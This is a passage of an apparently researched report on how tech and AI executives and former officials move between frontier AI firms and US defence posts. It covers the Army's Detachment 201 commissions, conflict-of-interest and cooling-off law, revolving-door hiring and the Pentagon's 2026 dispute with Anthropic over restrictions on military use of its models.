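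The timing of OpenAI's contract is poor evidence that Weil's commission helped the company win it, although the timing looks bad. Such a contract takes longer than a few days to negotiate, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won similar ones a month later without an executive in the unit.

### Rank, hours and training

The Army brought in the members of Detachment 201 through direct commissioning, an existing legal power that lets the armed forces take civilians with professional skills straight into the officer ranks. Doctors, lawyers, veterinarians and chaplains commonly join this way, and most start as captains or majors, according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. The technology executives joined as lieutenant colonels and command nobody. Career officers usually reach that rank well into their second decade of service and may then command a battalion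 of 300 to 1,000 soldiers.

The law allows direct commissions up to colonel, but appointing the executives as colonels would have required the Senate's approval. The Army made them lieutenant colonels, the highest rank it could give them without that approval. It may have done so for convenience, but the choice also removed an opportunity for senators to ask about the executives' shareholdings.

Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the officers sign an eight-year Reserve contract and must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days. They can do much of the work remotely. Military.com estimated the pay at about $10,000 a year, depending on the time served. Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir shares the year before, promised to give his pay to a charity for soldiers and their families.

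The first four officers had up to two weeks of training, partly online and partly at Fort Benning in Georgia, instead of the usual six-week course. Army officials first said the four would take the Army's fitness test, then said they would not. Army spokesman Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard has since said that the 2026 group must meet all the requirements of the standard course, including weapons qualification and annual fitness tests, though through a mix of online and in-person sessions. Candidates also need ten years' experience and a record of building up organisations. The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in a directly commissioned officer from more than 18 months to about six.

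### What the officers advise on

The Army at first described the unit's work in general terms. Colonel Dave Butler, a spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, gave the example of how to recruit and train people with technical skills. He said he did not expect the work to centre on established weapons programmes or large purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025).

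A year later the Army was more specific, saying the first group had influenced work on munitions supply data, investment in the Army's own arsenals and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and for defence against drones. In an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the officers had spent time with units and had helped the Army to place software developers in fighting formations such as the 4th Infantry Division. He said they had also identified critical munitions supply chains where manufacturing could go faster, and worked on adapting self-driving car technology to flying and seagoing robots.

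The officers advise senior Army leaders, mostly in what Howard called "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions". He also told Baker (2026), for *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit as reservist senior officers*, that they directly advise Army teams making technical changes to systems. This is closer to practical decisions than Butler's description suggested. The Army has not said which officer worked on what, or which decisions the advice changed. "Influenced" could mean that a general changed an investment plan or that an officer made a useful remark in a meeting.

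The Navy began a similar recruitment drive in June 2026, for a reserve group called the Navy Innovation Unit. *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the unit also offers direct commissions to people who keep their private jobs, and that it wants skills in AI, cybersecurity, robotics and quantum technology. But the Navy mainly wants people who build things. It judges candidates partly on their patents, published research and contributions to open-source software, and it welcomes early employees of start-ups. The Army has also opened direct commissions to people with three to five years in technology jobs, who join as lieutenants and captains. These schemes may well do more for the armed forces' technical skills than seven executives can, but they matter less to Mills's argument, which concerns the people at the top of each hierarchy.

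### The conflict-of-interest law

The main legal limit on the officers is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It forbids anyone working for the executive branch from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. The ban also applies to the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, a current employer and any organisation with which the person is negotiating for a job.

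Section 208 forbids participation through recommendations and "the rendering of advice" as well as through decisions. If a general asked Bosworth, as an Army officer, to compare the headsets competing for the Army's order, Bosworth would risk breaking the law by answering, even though the general would make the choice. Steve Warren, then an Army spokesman, therefore addressed only part of the concern when he assured reporters that the executives were "not making acquisition decisions".

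The law is much weaker on general advice, because it applies only to a "particular matter". The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definition of Particular Matter* says the term covers decisions focused on specific people or organisations, or on an identifiable class of them, but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. The term clearly includes a contract but not a plan to train more soldiers in programming. Advice that the Army should buy more commercial AI is harder to classify. It could be worth more to Palantir or OpenAI than any one contract, but the law might not cover it because so many companies would benefit. The government says it reads the term broadly, so much would depend on how an Army lawyer described the task.

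The rules for reservists depend on how long they serve. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 202* treats a reserve officer on active duty solely for training as a "special Government employee", a category that also covers people the government takes on for temporary duties of up to 130 days a year. A reservist who volunteers for a period of active duty longer than 130 days counts as a full government officer. The minimum commitment in Detachment 201 is far shorter than that.

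Special employees must obey section 208 like everyone else, but some other rules are looser for them. The *General Reserve Matrix*, a summary table from the DoD Standards of Conduct Office, lists reservists on training duty as exempt from section 209, which bans outside pay for government work. So a company could keep paying an executive for days spent in uniform. The limits on representing outsiders before the government are also narrower, and generally cover cases involving specific parties that the reservist personally worked on as a government employee. After more than 60 days' service in a year, the limits extend to any case involving specific parties that is pending in the same agency.

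Reservists spend nearly all their time off duty, when most of these rules do not apply. The U.S. Navy's personnel policy *Civilian Employment of Inactive Duty Navy Reservists* (2005) explains that off-duty reservists keep their rank but do not count as government employees. The Pentagon's ethics regulation applies to them off duty only if they use their military position. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Advisory 14-03* (2014), guidance without legal force, gives the example of a reservist who wears a uniform to collect a private award. Wearing the uniform does not make the regulation apply, but asking the audience to donate to the reservist's unit does.

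Two seemingly contradictory reports could both be true because the rules distinguish between duty and private time. Military.com reported in 2025 that the executives would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Howard told DefenseScoop in 2026 that recusal was mandatory in "any matter affecting the financial interests" of the officers. Sankar must stay out of any matter that affects Palantir while he is on duty, but he can still help the company sell to the Army when he is off duty, provided he doesn't use his rank to do so. The officials he deals with will probably know his rank even if he doesn't mention it.

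### What the public can check

Before giving the officers any work, the Army requires each to file a confidential financial disclosure, and its lawyers review every task. The officers take ethics training each year, and Howard said the law bars them from choosing suppliers. In June 2026 the Army had not yet assigned the three new officers to projects because it was still reviewing their forms. The review is a real safeguard, and the Army seemed less careful in 2025, when it commissioned the executives before it could say what they would do.

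Miller gave the most specific account of an officer's limits, saying that Sankar could not work on AI programmes in his reserve role and had instead been helpful on talent management. If the Army enforces that limit strictly, it loses Sankar's advice on the subject he knows best. Talent management is a rather modest role for the chief technology officer of one of the Army's main software suppliers, who also campaigns publicly for changes to Pentagon procurement.

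Outsiders mostly have to rely on the Army's assurances about the other officers. Their disclosure forms are confidential because of their rank, whereas generals file public reports. An official may waive section 208 in writing if an officer's financial interest is too small to affect the work. The Army must give a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks, though it may black out parts. Journalists and watchdogs have no similar right to see the lawyers' reviews of each task.

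Weil's change of job may not have ended his conflict of interest. Under Section 208, the conflict arising from an employer's interests ends when an executive leaves, but the officer's own investments also count. In 2025 Task & Purpose reported that Weil's stock options in OpenAI could be worth several hundred million dollars if the company went public. McGrew had worked at both Palantir and OpenAI. Any shares that either man has kept could still disqualify him from advising on those companies' business, and only the confidential disclosure forms would show whether he has kept any.

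### The watchdogs' objections and the Army's answers

On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee that campaigns on government ethics, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. MeriTalk reported that the group warned in its letter that the executives might favour their own companies or use confidential government information to help them. By then the Pentagon had awarded more than $1 billion in contracts to Palantir and its subsidiaries.

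The comparison exaggerates the officers' authority, since they were not given control of a budget. The letter's argument about information is stronger. Section 208 restricts which matters an officer takes part in, but an officer in a company meeting still knows what a general said about the Army's worst problems. Other rules forbid using confidential government information for private gain, but such use is hard to detect when the information helps an executive decide which product to develop next. The commissions add informal and personal knowledge to the briefings that OpenAI already gets under its contract.

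Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, analysts and congressional aides, and found strong support for bringing people with technical skills into the military. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought a war in the Pacific would require more of them, including logistics experts from companies like UPS. But nearly all those interviewed criticised how the Army had introduced the scheme. An adviser in Congress was worried when "it isn't obvious what rich guys get out of something". Several interviewees worried that rival companies would suspect favouritism in any later deal with Palantir, Meta or OpenAI.

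The Army says that favouring particular companies would be against its own interests, since it wants more companies to compete for its business. It is sincere about this, and has been openly impatient with its traditional suppliers. But a competition open to everyone can still favour the companies that helped describe the problem to be solved, so the legal reviews are a better answer to concerns about favouritism than the Army's good intentions.

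The Army has also had to explain why the executives need uniforms, since the Pentagon has long taken advice from civilians. Miller answered that the executives wanted to serve, that they could be sent to war, and that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. Bosworth said he had accepted "in a personal capacity" because he wanted to advance American technology. There is no good reason to doubt that patriotism was a motive. Miller's answer would have been more persuasive if the first four executives had gone through the same training as other new officers. By citing how soldiers respond to a uniform, he also conceded that the rank is useful because it changes how people listen.

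### Knudsen's commission in 1942

Butler defended the unit by citing precedent. "We've done this over and over when our nation needed top talent," he said, adding that the Army used to do it in wartime and was now doing it in advance. The best-known example is William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors in 1940 to help organise defence production for President Roosevelt. In January 1942 the Army commissioned him as a lieutenant general, four ranks above lieutenant colonel, and put him in charge of speeding up production for the War Department.

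Knudsen had far more power in the government than any member of Detachment 201. He worked full time on the country's largest industrial problem and could press manufacturers, including his old company, to change what they made. He still had friends throughout the industry and was likely to see problems as a carmaker would, but he had given up the presidency of General Motors to take the job and no longer ran a company that sold to the Army.

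The new officers are more like the "dollar-a-year men" of the same period, executives who took a token government salary while their companies kept paying them. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman attacked that arrangement in 1942 because it divided the executives' loyalties. The executives in Detachment 201 also have divided loyalties, but they have much less authority than the dollar-a-year men, who often directly helped run war production.

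By Mills's standard, the unit is a weak interlock. Sankar and Bosworth are near the top of very large companies, but a lieutenant colonel ranks near the bottom of those who meet in the Pentagon's senior offices. Military.com described the rank as often the minimum needed to attend meetings there. It also judged that the executives' civilian jobs probably gave them more influence than their commissions did. As Palantir's chief technology officer, Sankar could already get a meeting with a general before he was commissioned in June 2025.

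The commissions mainly give the executives access and standing. As officers, they have regular contact with Army leaders, see problems from the inside and meet soldiers as colleagues rather than as salespeople. This can affect decisions indirectly by changing which options the leaders think of, a kind of influence Mills took seriously. It is unknown whether this has changed a major decision, because the Army has given little detail about the officers' work.

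The arrangement could also become more important with time. Knudsen's service ended with the war, but the first four executives signed contracts that run until 2033, past the next two presidential elections. By then, most of the generals they advise will have retired, and some of the younger officers who worked with them will be senior enough to decide what the Army buys.

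## People who move between AI firms and national security posts

The executives who serve in the Army Reserve keep their company jobs. More often, people leave a job in industry or government before taking one in the other, which critics call the revolving door. Charles Wilson and Joseph McNarney, two of Mills's examples, both moved this way. Frontier AI firms have hired many former officials since 2024, but few people have gone from those firms into senior national security posts. Senior officials with business backgrounds come mainly from investment firms and from companies that sell weapons or data services to the Pentagon.

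### From government to the AI firms

The highest-ranking military recruit is Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who ran the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency. He joined OpenAI's board and its new Safety and Security Committee in June 2024, a few months after leaving the NSA. OpenAI was trying to convince sceptics that it took safety seriously, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). Directors have a say in who runs a company, so his seat is a tie at the level of Mills's command posts. Nakasone is an expert in computer security, which matters a great deal to a company whose models foreign governments would like to steal, whereas General Marshall, by du Pont's account, knew nothing of industry.

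Responsible Statecraft argued at the time that Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board would help make military uses of AI seem normal. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, called it a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". OpenAI later moved into military work, but Nakasone's presence probably doesn't explain this, because Google and xAI did the same without a former NSA director on their boards.

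Katrina Mulligan, a senior Pentagon official for special operations under President Biden, now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. In early June 2025 she said she was working on projects with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the industrial base, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract later that month. Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff), works on national security policy at OpenAI.

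OpenAI has also hired from the Trump administration. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ball, who helped shape the administration's early AI policy at the White House, agreed in June 2026 to lead a new OpenAI team on frontier AI policy and the company's own governance. Paul Christiano, who has worked at the Commerce Department centre that works on AI standards, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee.

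Anthropic's recruits include Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, and James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 to 2025. That office studies how new technology and other slow changes affect military power. The Trump administration closed it in March 2025 and reopened a smaller version in October. Baker joined Anthropic in 2026 to study how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. In an interview for Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, he said that people spend too little time thinking about AI systems that improve themselves, and that he doubted whether present institutions would survive in the long term. Anthropic hired him while the government was removing its models from federal agencies, so the aim can't have been a quick Pentagon contract, but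 the company may well want people whom Washington respects.

The hires from the intelligence agencies are easier to explain, because AI firms face a real threat from spies and the agencies that catch foreign spies are an obvious place to find people who know how spies work. Reported cases include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025.

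Anthropic's national security advisory council fits this explanation less well. Its members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. They can advise on espionage, but they presumably also know many of the people who decide what the intelligence agencies buy.

Firms also need staff who can handle secret material. Only the government can grant a security clearance, which may take many months, so a former official who still has one can start sooner. Some jobs require inside knowledge of how an agency works. In its job advertisement *Head of Government Cyber Integration*, OpenAI asks for a senior leader in government cybersecurity to help public agencies defend their networks with AI. A capable salesperson with no government experience would struggle in that job.

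### Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI

Dan Driscoll went from running the Army to joining OpenAI in two months. As Army Secretary from early 2025, he oversaw nearly a million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilian staff. The White House confirmed his departure on 31 August 2026, and his last full day was 2 September. He gave no public reason for leaving, according to ABC News' *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (2026).

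On 2 November, OpenAI announced that former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll would become its "Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization", a new post. He would advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with a particular focus on American allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the announcement linked the post to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for helping allies and partners withstand cyberattacks.

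Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University's business school, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI was continuing to hire significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government agencies. Driscoll's record gives some support to this view. As Army Secretary, he pushed for commercial software in place of custom-built systems, a policy that helps OpenAI, though it also helps hundreds of other software companies. His new job is to explain what military institutions need, which would also be useful to anyone designing a product for the Pentagon.

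But Driscoll was an odd choice if OpenAI wanted access to Defense Secretary Hegseth. He and Hegseth had clashed over promotions and over how far to modernise the Pentagon. Hegseth had ousted General Randy George, the Army's top officer and an ally of Driscoll, and George's replacement had cancelled a drone programme that Driscoll championed. Driscoll is, though, a friend and former law school classmate of Vice President JD Vance, and he gets on well with both parties in Congress.

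### What the cooling-off rules forbid

Two laws limit what Driscoll may do for OpenAI. The older one, 18 U.S.C. § 207, is a criminal statute that covers former officials across the executive branch. The second, section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act, covers senior people who leave the Pentagon. Its ban lasts two years for three- and four-star officers and their civilian equivalents, and one year for one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents. An Army Secretary outranks every general in the Army, so the two-year ban presumably applies to Driscoll.

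| Rule | What Driscoll may not do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| § 207(a)(1) | Try to influence a federal agency or court, on OpenAI's behalf, about a contract or other specific case that he worked on himself | Permanent |
| § 207(a)(2) | Do the same for specific cases that came under his authority in his last year, even if he never dealt with them | September 2028 |
| § 207(c) | Contact anyone at the Pentagon on OpenAI's behalf to seek official action on any subject | September 2027 |
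| § 207(f) | Represent or advise a foreign government in order to influence a US official's decision | September 2027 |
| Section 1045 | Lobby senior officials on Pentagon matters, or do background work for such lobbying | September 2028, if the two-year ban applies |

None of these rules stops Driscoll from working for OpenAI. The main bans in section 207 cover contact with officials, so he may tell colleagues at OpenAI how the Army chooses software, which generals to see and what objections to expect, and they can then contact the Army themselves.

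Section 1045 narrows this gap because it also covers planning and research for lobbying contacts. But it borrows its definitions from the general law on lobbying, which counts contact with generals, admirals and political appointees as lobbying. Those definitions leave out colonels and ordinary contracting officers, who handle much of the buying, and some routine exchanges, such as a written answer to an official's request for information. Section 1045 also sets no penalty of its own.

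Driscoll is still allowed to lobby Congress. He can also approach the CIA about its own purchases, because the CIA is not part of the Pentagon. The rule on foreign governments affects him more than most former officials because of his work with allies. For example, he can explain OpenAI's products to an allied defence ministry, but until September 2027 he cannot advise that ministry on how to win an export licence from Washington.

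When Driscoll and OpenAI began to discuss his second job matters more than the length of the gap between the two jobs. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that binds the reserve officers, also covers job talks. It required Driscoll to stay out of Army business involving OpenAI once the talks began, but only if they began before September. Another law requires senior Pentagon officials who worked on contracts above $10 million to obtain a written ethics opinion before they take pay from a defence contractor within two years of leaving. Publishing those opinions would resolve many questions about individual cases, but the Pentagon does not routinely do so.

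### From technology and finance to government

Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, co-founded and ran Cerberus Capital Management. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes it as a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was a senior executive at the ride-hailing company Uber. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Kratsios joined Scale AI after holding technology posts in the first Trump administration, including acting head of the Pentagon research office that Emil Michael now runs.

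None of these four came from a frontier AI firm. Elon Musk, by contrast, ran xAI while leading DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, in early 2025. But he held the government role for only about four months and left shortly before his public quarrel with Trump.

The numbers are larger below the top posts. The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* cites a ProPublica count of more than three dozen people in federal posts with ties to Musk, Marc Andreessen, the Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel or the Anduril founder Palmer Luckey, as their employees, allies or investors. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary of defence for critical technologies, has also been a venture capital adviser. He recently assured companies that if they move fast enough, "the Department's checkbook is open".

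Democrats have recruited from the technology world too. Jason Matheny, who held several senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to bring in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest. Such ties are looser than having worked for the company, and people who worry about the risks of AI may simply have agreed with one another.

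People entering government must generally stay out of matters involving clients they represented in the previous year, as Senator Warren's office pointed out in a letter to 16 inspectors general about former lobbyists in the administration. Section 208 also applies to them. Neither rule can change what an official believes. Someone who has spent years at Anduril may favour start-ups over established arms makers long after selling every share, and that preference may be justified. Mills described this kind of shared outlook.

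The government argues that it needs such appointees because they understand the technology. Feinberg's skill is in finance, which can also be useful because the Pentagon spends heavily with companies whose accounts he can read. But these appointments are not secure. *White House reviews candidates to replace Hegseth deputy, sources say* (Stone, Banco and Jeans, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the White House had considered possible replacements for Feinberg.

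### The Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board, formed in 1985, gives independent advice to the defence secretary, the deputy secretary and the Pentagon's head of policy. Hegseth dismissed all its members in April 2025, saying the department needed "fresh thinking", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. He appointed 15 new members in the summer of 2026. The Department of War named Robert Lighthizer, a former trade representative, as chair and Norm Coleman, a former senator, as vice chair.

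The best-known member of the Defense Policy Board is Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and Anduril. The UnPopulist's *Trump Toady Pete Hegseth Is Quietly Continuing to Refashion* quotes a report in The Hill that the Pentagon has contracts with all three. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril an agreement worth up to $20 billion. Andreessen also sits on the president's science council, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at his firm, runs the federal government's personnel office, according to Common Dreams. Theo Wold, a senior counselor at Palantir, and Blake Masters, a technology investor who used to work for Peter Thiel, also joined the board.

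Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* counts at least eight of the board's 15 members as having close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. In 2003 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies with defence contracts. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't show that the share has risen from 30 to 53 per cent. The recent eight include Coleman, who lobbies for Saudi Arabia, and several consultants. The other members are not obviously sympathetic to the arms industry. One of them, the magazine editor Daniel McCarthy, said there was "no reason" for the United States to join the 12-day war with Iran in 2025.

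Andreessen's defenders say that for decades the Pentagon bought overpriced equipment on twenty-year schedules while start-ups overtook it in drones and AI, so it should listen to the people who backed those start-ups. The Next Web accepts that this is partly true, but objects that an investor who stood to profit would make the same argument. Nothing suggests that Andreessen has acted improperly. He files the same confidential disclosure as the reserve officers, and section 208 leaves the same gap for general advice. If he told Hegseth to spend less on aircraft carriers and more on drones, the companies his firm has backed could gain a great deal.

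The board can only recommend. Another body, which advises Hegseth and the Joint Chiefs on science and innovation, also draws on private-sector leaders, according to RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026). Such boards let investors advise defence officials regularly. It is harder to establish whether their advice changes anything, since a defence secretary who chose every member may mostly hear views he already held.

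### Investments by officials and relatives

In June 2026 Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX shares on the day the company went public. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon, including a $4.16 billion Space Force deal in May. It has no contracts with the Army, according to *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026). An Army spokesman, Major Pete Nguyen, said Obadal bought the shares through an ordinary online broker and had no dealings with SpaceX. He said the shares were worth "well below" the limit under which officials may ignore a holding.

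That limit is $15,000 in publicly traded shares when an official works on a contract or similar specific matter, so the Army's legal answer looks sound. Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Levinthal that officials should not have any money in companies that do business with their agencies. That rule would be easier to enforce, but a few thousand dollars of SpaceX shares is a weak reason to suspect Obadal's judgement. His years at Anduril are a stronger tie. Obadal promised to resign from the company in an ethics agreement he made before the Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47.

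A larger investment involves the president's family. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at the venture capital firm 1789 Capital and led its investment in Reflection AI, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements on classified networks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats the investment as a warning sign of self-dealing, but it gives no evidence that Trump Jr. sought the agreement and prints no reply from him or 1789 Capital.

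The Pentagon may have had its own reason to choose Reflection. The company plans to release open models that customers can run on their own computers, which might appeal to a military that has just quarrelled with one supplier. But section 208 would be of little help if the investment did influence the choice, because it does not cover the interests of an official's adult children or apply to the president.

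### Counting the people who move

The largest count of moves into the AI industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials on 3 August 2026. Nine days later the figure was over 100, according to its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three.

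The researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, to include chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultants and venture capital firms. The officials came from every part of government, and many had nothing to do with defence. Some of those at OpenAI had worked at the Justice Department or the Treasury.

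The count has no comparison group, because the Revolving Door Project does not report how many senior Biden officials there were, or how many joined banks, law firms and universities instead. A hundred could be unusually high, or it could be what any fast-growing industry would attract when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The list also leaves out Trump's officials, so it can't show whether AI firms prefer one party. The Revolving Door Project admits that some civil servants may have left because of the Trump administration's cuts, but argues that they could have found work outside AI.

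Two older counts of former officers and officials at arms makers are more useful in this respect, although they measured different things. In 1969 Senator William Proxmire reported that about 100 of the largest military contractors employed 2,072 retired officers of the rank of colonel, Navy captain or above, nearly triple the 721 found in a similar count ten years earlier. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed more than 1,700 former senior and purchasing officials in 2019, an average of more than 120 per company. All of them had left the Pentagon in the previous five years.

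OpenAI's 22 is small compared with that average, but OpenAI is a much younger company and earns far less from the Pentagon. Repeating the OpenAI count in two or three years, using the same definition, would give a better comparison.

Biden's former officials are also poorly placed to win favours from the Trump administration. The Revolving Door Project thinks AI companies are hedging in case Democrats win back the White House. Anthropic's spending on lobbyists fits this theory, since the outside firms it paid $1.54 million in the first half of 2026 include Ballard Partners, which has links to Trump. If firms do hire people from whichever party is out of power, they are building ties that will outlast an election, which is closer to Mills's idea of an elite than seeking favours from the current administration.

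### Telling expertise from influence

A former official brings a company both knowledge and contacts, and a job title rarely shows which of them the company is paying for. Researchers can separate the two by looking at what happens when the contacts lose their posts, since the former official then loses access but keeps the knowledge. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen did this for lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. The lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 per cent when that senator left office, so clients had been paying partly for access.

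The same method could apply to the AI firms. If OpenAI gave Driscoll a larger role with the Pentagon as soon as Hegseth left, while the legal limits on Driscoll were unchanged, that would suggest that the firm valued his access. If his work stayed with allied governments no matter who ran the Pentagon, expertise would be the better explanation.

Contract records could also help show whether these hires bring firms influence or expertise. Influence would be a likely cause if firms that hire from a particular Pentagon office later won more business from that office than from others, and more than similar firms without such hires. The case would be stronger if they won the contracts without competition or on unusually good terms. Better work for the same money would suggest expertise instead. This test needs many contracts, and the frontier AI firms have few public ones.

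Records of meetings would be the most direct evidence of whether someone was hired for access to officials. A former FBI agent who guards OpenAI's offices has little reason to meet the officials who buy software, whereas someone hired for access would meet them often. But federal lobbying reports list only the agency a lobbyist contacted, not the official, and they omit contacts by former officials who don't register as lobbyists.

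## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using them, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic employed former national security officials, held a top-secret clearance and had done military work for two years, but these ties did not protect it. This is the clearest case so far in which the head of a frontier AI firm and the leaders of the government wanted incompatible things.

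### Claude's place in classified systems

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other contractors built Claude into their own products.

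Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These bans existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

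### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin found these exchanges respectful throughout. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published a long essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

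Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

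### The events of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks within hours.

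These orders went far beyond ending a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked them on 26 March. As an example of their reach, it noted that the National Endowment for the Arts could no longer have used Claude to design its website. A company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its notice of the designation the same day and sued five days later.

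### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, not suppliers, have the right to decide how the military uses AI. Congress makes the laws on force and surveillance, and an elected president commands the armed forces within them, whereas a company answers to its owners. If every supplier could forbid uses of its own choosing, soldiers would have to follow private rules that no voter had approved and that changed with each model. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, but it still objected to Anthropic having the authority to forbid them, as reported in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

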